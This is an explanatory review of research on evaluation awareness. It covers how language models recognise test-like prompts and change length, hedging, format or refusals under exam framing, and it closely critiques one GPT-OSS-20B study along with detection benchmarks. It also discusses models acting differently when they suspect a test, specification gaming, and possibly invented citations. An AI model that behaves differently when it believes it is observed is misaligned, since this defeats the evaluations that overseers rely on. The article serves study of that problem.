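# Exam-like framing in language models: its effect on length, style and accuracy

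## What is exam-like framing, and what does it mean for a model to recognise a test?

A large language model takes a written request, the prompt, and generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers measure what these models can do mostly by giving them problems, and the text around the problems often resembles an exam paper, with a rubric, a request to show working or a notice that someone will grade the answer. This wording is exam-like framing. Everyday framing words the same task as an ordinary user or a production system would. If the wording alone changes what a model writes, or how often it is right, scores on exam-like prompts may be a poor guide to how the model performs in ordinary use.

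Take the multiplication 347 × 86, whose answer is 29,842. In exam-like framing it might read:

> Mathematics assessment, Question 4. Calculate 347 × 86. Show your working step by step. You earn marks for method as well as for the final answer, and an examiner will review your reasoning. Work carefully and state any uncertainty.

In everyday framing:

> need 347 × 86 for an invoice, just the number pls

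The arithmetic is identical, and nearly everything else differs.

| Cue | Exam-like version | Everyday version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | assessment header, question number | none |
| Form of answer | working, step by step | the number alone |
| Grading notice | marks for method and answer | none |
| Oversight notice | an examiner reads the reasoning | none |
| Call for caution | work carefully, state uncertainty | none |
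| Reason for asking | none | an invoice |
| Register | formal, full sentences | clipped, informal |

Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) used much the same features in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, which compared the two framings on one openly downloadable model, GPT-OSS-20B. Some features in the table, such as a question number, only suggest a test, but others are instructions. "Show your working" asks for a longer answer, so a model that follows it will write more even if nothing else in the prompt resembles an exam.

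Some benchmarks don't require the model to show its working. The prompts in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a set of questions on the foundations of early literacy, call for only the letter of the correct option or an answer of one to three words. So a prompt that calls for only a bare answer doesn't necessarily come from everyday use.

Other cues are in the task material. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined the reasons models gave for calling something a test. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, these included particular formatting, synthetic web pages and "flag" structures (in security exercises, a flag is a planted string that the solver has to find). The strongest models sometimes named the benchmark.

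Models also differ in how they interpret the same cue. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a realistic office task, building a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, that included the line "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the line as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 classed the task as practical work, on the grounds that real workflows also include review criteria.

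### Scoring an answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. The main score is usually accuracy, the share of tasks whose final answer is marked correct. For the multiplication, a short program can take the last whole number in the response and compare it with 29,842. For multiple-choice items, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* uses text matching to find the chosen letter, and uses a second language model when the matching fails.

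Such a rule ignores everything about the response except the answer, so researchers who care about style need separate measures. Ahmed and colleagues count a response as answer-only if a single number remains once their program has stripped out code markers and punctuation. They detect hedging by searching for words such as "might" and "probably". Four possible replies to the invoice question show how these measures come apart:

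- "29842" is correct and answer-only.
- "347 × 86 = 29842" is correct but fails the answer-only check.
- "It is probably 29842" is correct, hedged, and also fails the check.
- "29742" passes the check and is wrong. With no hedge and no refusal, it is a confident error.

A downstream program that expects one bare number would accept the last of these and choke on the second.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. It can be visible as part of the reply (347 × 80 = 27,760, then 347 × 6 = 2,082, then the sum) or hidden in separate text that the user never sees, or sees only in summary. This complicates any claim that a model "wrote more", because a request to show working should lengthen the visible reply, but the hidden text might grow, shrink or stay the same length.

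Outsiders often cannot check whether a model suspected a test, because they cannot see its full reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how a model's surroundings affect its behaviour, searched for remarks about testing only in models whose reasoning was consistently available. In many other cases, the researchers had only summaries or no reasoning at all. Summaries can leave things out. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how models' own values shape their answers, compared raw and summarised reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, and the raw text scored higher for signs that the model suspected a test.

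### Capability, and the claim about exam wording

Capability means what a model can do under good conditions. Accuracy under one prompt is only a sample of it. Suppose a model correctly answers a multiplication problem with 29,842 when it has room to write out the partial products, but answers 29,742 when it must reply with a number alone. Its capability is the same in both cases, but a benchmark that used only the terse prompt would record a failure. A benchmark can also overstate how well a model performs in ordinary use, if the test prompt elicits careful work that ordinary users never get.

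Ahmed and colleagues conclude from an experiment that exam cues change the length and style of a model's answers but leave accuracy largely unchanged. If that holds generally, exact-match scores are more reliable than they seem, because only the final answer counts and extra text has no effect. The risk would be greater with human or model graders who reward thoroughness or tidy presentation, since they might rate a longer answer higher even when it is no better. If accuracy does change with the wording, a score depends on both the model and the exam, and further testing is needed before applying it to everyday use.

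### Telling, saying and acting

Ahmed and colleagues use "evaluation awareness" to mean a change in behaviour, in this case the change of style. Other researchers use the term differently, and much confusion in the literature comes from switching between these meanings. Li and colleagues mean the ability to tell tests from real use. Reports on new models often count how frequently a model's output mentions, unprompted, that it may be under test. This is verbalised evaluation awareness, and a typical instance in a chain of thought would be "This appears to be a test." Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, argue for distinguishing between recognition, verbalisation and action, and the evidence supports them.

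A model can internally represent the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models of 7 to 49 billion parameters using a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated benchmark prompts from real user prompts better than chance. The researchers then collected 3,000 responses per model to prompts from an honesty benchmark and had another model rate each one for signs of evaluation awareness. At least 93.9% of every model's responses showed none.

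The two signals were also only weakly correlated across prompts (below 0.19). I would not put much weight on that figure, because a correlation is hard to detect when almost every response scores zero, and the rater had instructions to choose the lower category when in doubt.

A model can say that it is being tested without changing its answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. It also cites Deckenbach and colleagues for the reverse case, in which training that gives a model knowledge about evaluations may make it behave more safely even when it never mentions a test.

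What models say about being tested and how they behave sometimes change together. In *Value Leakage*, most models mentioned testing more often and showed much less bias when a notice before each prompt said it was part of an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) found that four models refused harmful requests more often when told they were being tested, in English and in five Indic languages. The prompts in both experiments disclosed the test, so the results don't show whether the models would have recognised it unaided.

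In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such measures correlate across models. They compared six measures over a pool of 37 open models and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. A high value on one measure is therefore little help in predicting the others. This matters for the GPT-OSS-20B experiment, which recorded changes in style but did not separately measure whether the model had recognised a test.

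### How well models tell tests from real use

Needham and colleagues made an early systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. They assembled 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split evenly between tests and real use, and between chat and agentic work (tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps). Nine leading models judged whether each transcript came from an evaluation. The researchers worded the question five ways to reduce the influence of any one phrasing. Two human reviewers also judged the transcripts for comparison.

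The results are reported as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The model gives every transcript a score for how test-like it seems. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript has a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, with ties counting as half.

AUROC = P(test score > real-use score) + ½ P(test score = real-use score)

Suppose three tests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two real conversations score 0.6 and 0.2. The test scores higher in five of the six test-conversation pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

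AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 0.1 to all five would leave it at 0.83, even though the model would then be more inclined to call anything a test. A model can therefore have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms, and The Decoder reports that all the models in the study overestimated how often they were looking at an evaluation.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, with an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, where the humans reached 0.996. Chat transcripts were harder, and the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 on them, compared with 0.81 for the humans. The Decoder describes the top models as nearly matching people, which is fair for chat but generous for agentic work. On agentic transcripts, Gemini ranked about one in 20 pairs of test and non-test transcripts wrongly, compared with one in 250 for the humans. The human figures are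 rough because they come from only two reviewers.

Li and colleagues report the newest comparable figures, from a test of 12 models released between April 2025 and March 2026 on 746 transcripts. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions per transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated an evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model had the highest AUROC.

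The difference between 0.83 and 0.89 is not a reliable measure of progress since Needham and colleagues' study, because the two studies used different transcripts and questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.76. Li and colleagues selected the questions separately for each model, having found that a fixed set could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08. Scores also depended partly on which model had written the real-use transcripts, and every judge rated text by Claude models as less test-like. The improvement within model families is better evidence of a trend, because those models were tested on the same benchmark. Li and colleagues give no human baseline, so their study cannot show whether any model now outperforms people.

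Both studies asked the models directly whether they were being tested. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. A model multiplying 347 by 86, for example, may never check whether it is being tested. The upper bound assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified.

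Even the upper bound is modest for smaller open models. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 chat transcripts of the kind Needham and colleagues used. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored near chance, while 24 of the 37 beat it. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with the study's figure of 0.819 for humans. A further question is how much of that success comes from recognising format alone. GPT-OSS-20B is within this size range but doesn't belong to any of the model families described in the study. It may be no better at the task than models of similar size, but an exam header could still lengthen its answers even if it doesn't recognise a test.

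## What changed when one model was given the same tasks in exam wording?

In October 2025, Ahmed and colleagues published six small experiments in which GPT-OSS-20B did the same kinds of task under exam-like and everyday framing. Exam-like framing nearly always lengthened the model's chain of thought, but its effect on accuracy was much less consistent. In the four experiments that used arithmetic, accuracy under exam-like framing ranged from 12.5 percentage points lower to 12.5 points higher than under everyday framing.

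### The model and the set-up

GPT-OSS-20B is the smaller of two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that OpenAI released in August 2025. According to OpenAI, it has 20.9 billion parameters, of which about 3.6 billion are active for any one token. Infosecurity Magazine reported that it could run on most desktops and laptops with 16 GB of memory. Users can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI used the high setting for its main published benchmark results, and Ahmed and colleagues used medium and high.

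Each experiment crossed the two reasoning levels with the two framings, giving four conditions. Each condition had between 19 and 50 runs, where a run is one response to one prompt. The six experiments produced 644 responses in all.

The sampling settings stayed the same throughout. At the chosen temperature of 1.0, the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so it may answer the same prompt differently on another run. The researchers fixed a single random seed to make the runs repeatable. They also capped each response at 2,048 tokens, and a model that reaches such a cap while still reasoning gives no answer. An OpenAI chart plots this model's accuracy against the combined length of its reasoning and answer, on an axis marked from 2,000 tokens upwards, but it covers competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions, which are far harder than Ahmed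 and colleagues' arithmetic.

### How a program scored the responses

A program scored every response and averaged the scores for each condition. The effect of the wording is the difference between two averages:

Δ = average under exam-like framing − average under everyday framing

Suppose 30 of 50 responses are correct under exam-like framing and 29 of 50 under everyday framing. The difference in accuracy is then 0.60 − 0.58 = +0.02, or one extra correct response.

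For most arithmetic tasks, the program checks the last whole number in the response, as in the invoice example. It re-encodes answers to base conversions before comparing them, and puts dates into a standard format. The answer-only check has a separate pattern for answers that aren't whole numbers, such as dates.

The program detects refusals the same way it detects hedging, with a word list that includes "cannot help", "disallowed" and "unsafe". It counts a wrong answer that matches neither list as a confident error. Nobody asked the model how sure it was, so "confident" means only that the listed words are absent.

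The paper's appendix defines chain-of-thought length as the number of characters of visible step text, but the tables for two of the experiments label the same measure "hidden" reasoning. The difference matters because a user would have to read extra visible steps, while extra hidden text mostly adds time and computing. The figures are good evidence that the model generated more reasoning text, though they don't reliably show whether that text was visible.

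Ahmed and colleagues also combine three of the differences into an Evaluation Awareness Index (EAI):

EAI = ⅓ [ z(Δ chain-of-thought length) + z(Δ hedging) − z(Δ answer-only compliance) ]

Here z standardises each difference by subtracting the average difference across all the experiments and reasoning levels, then dividing by the standard deviation. A high index means that exam-like framing lengthened the reasoning, increased hedging and reduced bare answers by more than it did elsewhere in the study. Because of the subtraction, the index always averages zero, so it can rank the experiments but can't show whether exam wording had an effect overall.

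### The results

Where the table gives two figures, the first is for the exam-like version and the second for the everyday version. A figure with a plus or minus sign is the difference between them. "Required form" means giving only the answer for arithmetic, using the correct wrapper for code, and giving exactly three identifiers for citations.

| Experiment | Reasoning | Runs per framing | Change in chain of thought (characters) | Accuracy | Required form | Hedging |
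| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic, rubric or casual wording | Medium | 50 | +363 | +0.02 | −0.42 | – |
| | High | 50 | +296 | +0.12 | −0.40 | – |
| Arithmetic, reasoning reviewed or answer only | Medium | 24 | +1,296 | 0.625 / 0.667 | 0.917 / 0.958 | 0.000 / 0.042 |
| | High | 24 | +1,111 | 0.750 / 0.667 | 0.875 / 1.000 | 0.083 / 0.000 |
| Arithmetic, Urdu rubric or casual English | Medium | 24 | +493 | 0.833 / 0.750 | 0.875 / 0.917 | 0.083 / 0.000 |
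| | High | 24 | +145 | 0.667 / 0.792 | 0.792 / 0.958 | 0.083 / 0.000 |
| Arithmetic, praise for caution or confidence | Medium | 24 | +547 | 0.625 / 0.625 | 1.000 / 0.917 | 0.125 / 0.042 |
| | High | 24 | +546 | 0.792 / 0.667 | 1.000 / 0.917 | 0.167 / 0.042 |
| Code repair | Medium | 19 | – | 0.37 / 0.37 | 1.00 / 0.95 | – |
| | High | 19 | – | 0.42 / 0.37 | 1.00 / 0.74 | – |
| Citations, strict or lenient rule | Medium | 20 | +136 | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.35 / – | 0.65 / about 0.75 |
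| | High | 20 | +3 | 0.25 / 1.00 | 0.25 / – | 0.75 / about 0.75 |

Accuracy for code repair is the share of responses that passed both the wrapper check and the content check. The two accuracy figures for citations were calculated under different marking rules, so they aren't comparable.

### Arithmetic under a rubric

The largest experiment used long multiplication, remainders, conversions between number bases, greatest common divisors, least common multiples, and calculations with dates and times. The exam-like prompts had rubric headers and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the everyday prompts were casual and asked for only the answer.

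At Medium, the average chain of thought was 1,249 characters under exam-like framing and 886 under everyday framing. At High, it was 1,025 and 729. Exam-like framing was associated with chains of thought about 41% longer at both levels. The model wrote less at High than at Medium under both framings, although a higher reasoning setting should make it write more. Ahmed and colleagues don't explain this, and it's another reason to be careful about what their length measure captured.

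With the exam wording, the model gave one more correct response out of 50 at Medium and six more at High. Answer-only compliance fell by 21 responses at Medium and 20 at High. This drop was almost inevitable because the exam wording required the model to show its steps, and any reply that does so fails the check.

Length increased on most types of problem, but by different amounts. It rose by 1,468 characters on base conversion at Medium, about four times the average increase, and by 440 on remainder problems at High.

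Ahmed and colleagues then asked whether the problems that gained the most text also gained the most accuracy. Across problems, the correlation between change in length and change in accuracy was about 0.07 at Medium and 0.27 at High. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other, which is less than 1% at Medium and about 7% at High.

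The authors conclude that extra length does not predict better answers, and on these problems it mostly didn't. But a weak correlation can't rule out a benefit from the exam wording as a whole. If accuracy rose by roughly the same amount on every problem, regardless of added length, the correlation would be close to zero even though the model was right more often. The 12-point gain at High is therefore still evidence against the authors' general claim, despite the weak correlation, though it rests on six responses.

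### When the prompt announced a review

Another experiment tested something closer to an oversight notice. One prompt told the model "your reasoning will be reviewed, show steps", while the other asked for only the final answer, as briefly as possible. The problems were again arithmetic, with 24 runs per condition.

This contrast produced the largest increases in length in the study, 1,296 characters at Medium and 1,111 at High. Accuracy barely changed. At Medium, the model answered 15 of 24 correctly with the notice and 16 without it; at High, the figures were 18 and 16. Ahmed and colleagues again describe the link between added length and added accuracy across problems as weak.

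The answer-only results are hard to reconcile with the prompts. A reply that shows its steps can't be a single number, so nearly every reply to "show steps" should have failed the check, yet 22 of 24 passed at Medium and 21 of 24 at High. Either the model mostly ignored the request and kept its steps in the hidden reasoning, where the user couldn't see the added 1,300 characters, or the program checked an extracted final answer instead of the whole reply. If the program checked only the extracted answer, "answer-only compliance" is weak evidence of what a user or a downstream program would have received.

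Ahmed and colleagues also report two confident errors at each reasoning level when the prompt announced a review, and four when it didn't. These counts don't fit their definition of a confident error. With the notice at the Medium level, the model gave nine wrong answers and the program found no hedging. All nine were confident errors unless seven of them were refusals, and the paper mentions no such refusals. The other three conditions have the same problem, so these counts are best left aside.

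### The Urdu headers

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the pattern carried over to another language by putting Urdu rubric headers around the arithmetic problems. The headers called for explicit step-by-step reasoning in formal Urdu, while the everyday version had a casual English header that called for only the final number. The program also recorded the share of letters in the final answer that were in Arabic script, to detect any Urdu there.

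With the Urdu header, the chain of thought was 493 characters longer at the Medium reasoning level and 145 longer at High than with the English header, and slightly fewer replies were bare numbers. Two of 24 replies at each level contained hedging, compared with none under the English header. The model answered more problems correctly with the Urdu header at Medium (20 of 24, compared with 18) but fewer at High (16, compared with 19).

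The paper reports a matching reversal in confident errors, which were more common with the English header at Medium and with the Urdu header at High. This adds little to the accuracy result, because hedging was so rare that nearly every wrong answer counted as confident.

Ahmed and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that evaluation awareness is "language-general", but the experiment can't support so broad a conclusion. It covers only one language besides English, and the two versions differed in language as well as in framing. Without an Urdu header in everyday wording, the effect of the rubric on the drop at High can't be separated from the effect of the Urdu.

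The everyday versions of the review test and the Urdu test both asked in English for only the final answer to an arithmetic problem. At High, the model answered 16 of 24 correctly in one and 19 of 24 in the other. Neither version contained exam wording, yet the gap between them is as large as the accuracy loss under the Urdu header.

### Praise for caution and praise for confidence

A fourth arithmetic experiment changed the incentive instead of the exam-like features of the prompt. One version praised caution and rewarded hedging where the model was unsure, while the other praised competence and rewarded confident, concise answers. The authors treat the first as the exam-like version, although an ordinary user could easily write either. The problems were base conversions, remainders, days of the week and dates.

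Praise for caution lengthened the hidden reasoning by about 546 characters at both the Medium and High levels, but shortened the visible replies. At Medium, the model got 15 of 24 right under each wording. At High, it got 19 of 24 right with praise for caution and 16 of 24 with praise for confidence.

The authors count four confident errors with wording that praised caution and eight with wording that praised confidence. They don't say which reasoning level these counts come from, but only the High results have few enough wrong answers to fit. They think the wording changed the mix of errors more than it changed the model's ability to solve the problems.

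At High, however, the model gave eight wrong answers under praise for confidence, all of them confident errors. Under praise for caution, it gave five wrong answers, four of them confident errors. Confident errors therefore fell by four, three because the model got more answers right and at most one because it hedged an answer that was still wrong.

Hedging was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. The program found hedging in four of the 24 cautious responses at High, and at least three of those four were correct. A user who double-checked only the hedged answers would have caught at most one of the five mistakes.

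Even that may overstate its use, because all 24 cautious responses passed the answer-only check. A bare number can't include "might" or "probably", so the hedging words must have been in some other text, most likely the hidden reasoning. If so, a user would have received 24 numbers, five of them wrong, with no sign of doubt.

Ahmed and colleagues summarise this experiment with an Incentive Sensitivity Index. It adds the increase in the rate of confident errors under praise for confidence to half the increase in the rate of hedging under praise for caution. With the figures at High, that gives:

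(0.333 − 0.167) + ½ (0.167 − 0.042) ≈ 0.23

A larger value means the incentive wording has a larger effect on the kinds of response the model gives. It doesn't distinguish a wrong answer that became hedged from one that became correct. Both changes reduce confident errors, but only the second improves accuracy.

### Code repair

In the code experiment, the model received short faulty programs in Python, JavaScript, Java or Go and had to return a corrected version inside a marked block, with no text outside it. Both framings had this requirement, so the comparison is cleaner than those in which only one framing asked for steps.

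The program checked that each reply contained the marked block and nothing else. It also searched the code for features that the correct repair should have, such as a particular import, a function signature, or the Python setting `ensure_ascii=False`, which stops accented letters and non-Latin scripts from turning into escape codes when a program writes data to a file. The program never ran the code, so it could reject a repair that worked by other means or accept one that had the right features but didn't work.

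At High, all 19 replies under exam-like framing passed the format check by using the correct wrapper, compared with 14 under everyday framing. Eight replies passed the content check under each framing, but only seven of those under everyday framing also passed the format check, compared with all eight under exam-like framing. At Medium, exam-like framing produced one more correctly wrapped reply, and seven replies passed both checks under each framing.

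Here exam wording shortened the model's replies. The format failures under everyday framing came from explanations the model wrote outside the marked block, which also made those replies longer. The main arithmetic experiment found the opposite effect, as exam wording reduced the share of bare answers from which a downstream program could easily extract a number. For software that accepts only the marked block, the exam-like prompt worked better, at least at High.

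The reported refusal rate under exam-like framing was 0.11, or about two replies in 19, but these were probably not refusals. Every exam-framed reply consisted only of the marked block, so the phrase counted as a refusal must have been inside it. The list of refusal phrases includes "unsafe", which could easily appear in a code comment.

Ahmed and colleagues describe the improvement in wrappers without an improvement in repairs as specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a requirement while missing its purpose. Their Spec-Gaming Score is one minus the share of replies that pass both checks. At High, it is 0.58 under exam-like framing and 0.63 under everyday framing. A failed attempt to fix a program raises this score as much as gaming the format does. The prompt did ask for the wrapper, and producing it more reliably didn't reduce the number of sound repairs. The result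 can be described as better formatting with no change in repairs, which doesn't imply that the model was gaming anything.

### Citations

In the last experiment, the model received a request for references with DOIs (digital object identifiers, the permanent codes that publishers assign to articles). It had no search tool, so it had to produce the codes from memory. The exam-like version required exactly three different DOIs in a numbered list, with no hedging and no sources such as Wikipedia. The everyday version allowed up to three DOIs, or a plain statement that the model was uncertain.

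Under the strict rule, seven of 20 replies at Medium and five of 20 at High contained exactly three DOIs. Under the lenient rule, every reply counted as correct, although nearly three-quarters contained no DOI and only expressed uncertainty. Exam-like framing therefore nominally lowered accuracy by 0.65 at Medium and 0.75 at High.

Most of this gap comes from the marking, because a reply that declined to give references earned full marks under one rule and none under the other. Ahmed and colleagues say that the exam-like prompt led the model to "try and hedge", while the everyday prompt led to "systematic avoidance", but their figures point to avoidance in both cases. Under the strict rule, 13 of 20 replies at Medium and 15 of 20 at High contained no DOI. Every reply contained either exactly three DOIs or none, and the rate of hedging is identical to the rate of replies with no DOI. The simplest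 explanation is that the model either gave the full list or declined, and declined about as often whether or not the prompt allowed this.

When a reply listed three DOIs, the program checked only that each string had the form of a DOI and that no two were the same. In their discussion, the authors cite "resolvable DOIs" as an example of content that exam wording left unchanged, but the experiment did not test whether any DOI led to an article. The five to seven successful replies under the strict rule may therefore include invented references. If they do, a model that obeyed the exam prompt would have served its user worse than one that declined.

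The increase in reasoning length was also the smallest in the study. The average rose from 468 to 604 characters at Medium and from 737 to 740 at High.

### How Ahmed and colleagues interpret the results

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that framing mainly affects "style priors", their term for the model's default tendencies in length, hedging and adherence to a required format, and leaves "underlying problem–solving weakly affected". They describe the exam-like style as a "be thorough" mode and regard the Urdu results as the same pattern in another language. They suggest that training has taught the model to associate rubrics and oversight notices with longer, more cautious writing, but they don't claim to have found this association inside the model.

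The evidence is strongest for length. Average chain-of-thought length increased in all ten comparisons with a reported figure, although the increase of three characters in the citation test at High is negligible. There is less evidence on hedging. In the review and Urdu experiments, no condition had more than two hedged replies out of 24, and the clearest increase came when the prompt explicitly rewarded hedging. The effect on format varied with the task. Exam-like framing reduced bare answers in three of the arithmetic experiments and improved the wrappers in code repair.

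The claim about accuracy fits the Medium results better than the High ones. At Medium, the differences on arithmetic were between −0.04 and +0.08. At High, accuracy was higher with the exam-like version in all three English experiments, by 0.12, 0.083 and 0.125, and lower only in the Urdu experiment. Ahmed and colleagues call these gains modest and inconsistent. Gains of 8 to 12 points would matter on most benchmarks if they held up in a larger sample, but each of these amounts to two to six responses.

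The authors say that the effects as a whole "are not noise", though they list moderate sample sizes and random sampling among the study's limitations. The other limitations are that the study tested a single model without tools, used pattern matching to judge content, and covered a narrow range of tasks and languages. The authors argue that keeping to one model isolates the effect of the wording.

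All the authors are affiliated with SparkVerse AI, a company that helped design, carry out and analyse the experiments. They declare this as a potential conflict of interest and report no specific grant funding. They released the prompts, the score for every run and the scripts in a public repository, so other researchers can recount the confident errors and check which text the program searched for hedging.

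## Was the model reacting to a test, or obeying a request to show its steps?

In the main GPT-OSS-20B experiments, the exam-like prompt asked for steps and the everyday prompt asked for the answer alone. A model that followed both instructions would write more under the first and give more bare numbers under the second, whether or not it could tell a test from an ordinary request. Ahmed and colleagues report longer reasoning and fewer bare answers as their main findings for arithmetic, so those results fit obedience at least as well as they fit a reaction to being tested.

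### What else changed with the wording

| Experiment | Test cue in the exam-like version | Other differences between the versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic under a rubric | Rubric headers | Steps or answer only; careful or casual tone |
| Reviewed reasoning | Notice of a review | Steps or the briefest possible answer |
| Urdu headers | Rubric headers | Steps or number only; Urdu or English |
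| Praise | None | Reward for hedging when unsure, or for confident, concise answers |
| Code repair | Exam-style wording | None in the required output |
| Citations | Strict rules | Exactly three DOIs, or up to three with permission to abstain; different marking |

The length effect roughly tracks how much the prompts differed in asking for steps or brevity. The chain of thought grew most in the review experiment, where one prompt asked for steps and the other for brevity, and least in the citation test, where neither prompt asked for steps. This is only suggestive, because the tasks also differed. The praise experiment fits this pattern less well, because the reasoning grew even though neither version asked for steps, but one version rewarded concise answers.

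It isn't clear how strongly the main arithmetic prompts asked for steps. The paper's overview of the experiments describes the exam version as "brief steps permitted", while the results section describes a request for step-by-step reasoning. If the model was obeying the prompt, permission should have a smaller effect than a request.

Code repair is the cleanest comparison, since both versions required the same form of output. At High, all five replies that broke the format came under everyday wording. If the wording made no difference, all five would come under the same wording about one time in 22. That would be fairly good evidence on its own, but the study compares many measures across six experiments, so one such result could easily be luck. The paper gives no chain-of-thought lengths for code repair, so this experiment doesn't show whether exam wording lengthens reasoning when the required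 output stays the same.

The bundled prompts are defensible because Ahmed and colleagues set out to compare benchmark-style prompts, which ask for visible reasoning and strict formatting, with the terse prompts used in production systems. Measuring the overall difference between the two doesn't require separating their parts. But the authors define evaluation awareness as a change that occurs "when models infer they are being tested", and their comparison can't isolate that inference because one prompt also tells the model to write more. They don't mention this in their list of limitations.

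### What "chain-of-thought length" measured

How much the request to show steps explains the results depends partly on which text got longer. The paper's appendix describes that text as visible, but some of its results describe it as hidden.

The answer-only figures help settle this. With praise for caution, every reply passed the answer-only check even though the chain of thought was longer, so the extra characters must have been outside the text the program checked. In the main arithmetic experiment, the everyday prompts asked for only the answer, yet the chain of thought at Medium still averaged 886 characters.

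The numbers make most sense if the program measured separate reasoning text that the model wrote before its reply. The appendix may call this text visible because the researchers, who ran the model on their own machine and stored its raw output, could see it. This is a guess, but anyone with the raw output could check it.

If the guess is right, obedience explains less than it first appears to. "Show your steps" is an instruction about the reply, and a model could follow it without reasoning for longer beforehand. But the model might also draft the steps in its reasoning before writing them out, or check its work more because of the request. Either would lengthen the hidden reasoning even if the model did not recognize a test.

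### What the output cap may have cut off

The 2,048-token cap applied to everything the model generated. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 8,000 characters of English prose, though arithmetic has fewer characters per token. In the main experiment, average chain-of-thought lengths were all under 1,300 characters, well below the cap. A few very long runs could still have reached it, but Ahmed and colleagues don't report how many did.

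If the cap stopped a run mid-reasoning, the program would probably take an intermediate result as the answer and mark it wrong. This would lower scores most for whichever wording produced longer reasoning, so the cap could hide a real gain from exam wording.

The answer-only figures limit how much the cap could explain, because a run with no final answer should fail the check. In the review experiment at High, all 24 replies to the everyday prompt passed, so the cap didn't cause the eight wrong answers among them. In the Urdu experiment at High, five of the 24 replies under the Urdu header failed the check, compared with one under the English header. If all five had reached the cap, that would explain the entire loss of three correct answers. The failures more likely came from steps written out in the reply, but the published figures can't rule out the cap.

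All this assumes that the program checked the reply itself. If it checked a number extracted from the raw output, a run that stopped halfway could pass too.

### Why the Evaluation Awareness Index averages zero

The Evaluation Awareness Index measures each change against the study's own average, so any effect common to all the comparisons cancels out. If exam wording had added another 1,000 characters to the chain of thought in every comparison, each change and the average would both be 1,000 larger, and the index would stay the same.

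Ahmed and colleagues publish all three components for six comparisons, and applying their formula gives the values below. The hedging and bare-answer columns show the change in the number of replies out of 24.

| Comparison | Reasoning length (characters) | Hedged replies | Bare answers | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review, Medium | +1,296 | −1 | −1 | −0.16 |
| Review, High | +1,111 | +2 | −3 | +0.70 |
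| Urdu, Medium | +493 | +2 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Urdu, High | +145 | +2 | −4 | +0.08 |
| Praise, Medium | +547 | +2 | +2 | −0.41 |
| Praise, High | +546 | +3 | +2 | −0.17 |

Reasoning got longer in all six comparisons, but the index is negative in four. The comparison with the largest increase in length has a negative score because one everyday reply contained hedging and no exam-framed reply did. The authors also tried a version based on medians, which removes the typical effect in the same way. If each change were divided by its standard deviation without first subtracting the average, zero would still mean no effect.

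### How wide the margins are on accuracy

Take the result at High for praise for caution against praise for confidence, 19 correct answers out of 24 against 16. For two independent groups of n runs with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the approximate 95% margin on the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

Here it comes to 1.96 × √(0.0069 + 0.0093), or about 0.25. The measured gain of 0.125 is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 37. The same calculation gives these intervals for all the arithmetic comparisons, taking accuracy in the rubric experiment as roughly 70%:

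| Experiment | Reasoning | Difference in accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric | Medium | +0.02 | −0.16 to +0.20 |
| | High | +0.12 | −0.06 to +0.30 |
| Review | Medium | −0.04 | −0.31 to +0.23 |
| | High | +0.08 | −0.17 to +0.34 |
| Urdu | Medium | +0.08 | −0.15 to +0.31 |
| | High | −0.13 | −0.37 to +0.12 |
| Praise | Medium | 0.00 | −0.27 to +0.27 |
| | High | +0.13 | −0.12 to +0.37 |

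Every interval includes both zero and a gain of ten points. Adding the eight comparisons together gives ten more correct answers in 244 runs under the exam-like wordings, a gain of about 4 points with an interval from −4 to +12. This total is only a rough guide because it mixes different kinds of wording, but it doesn't support a confident claim that accuracy stayed the same.

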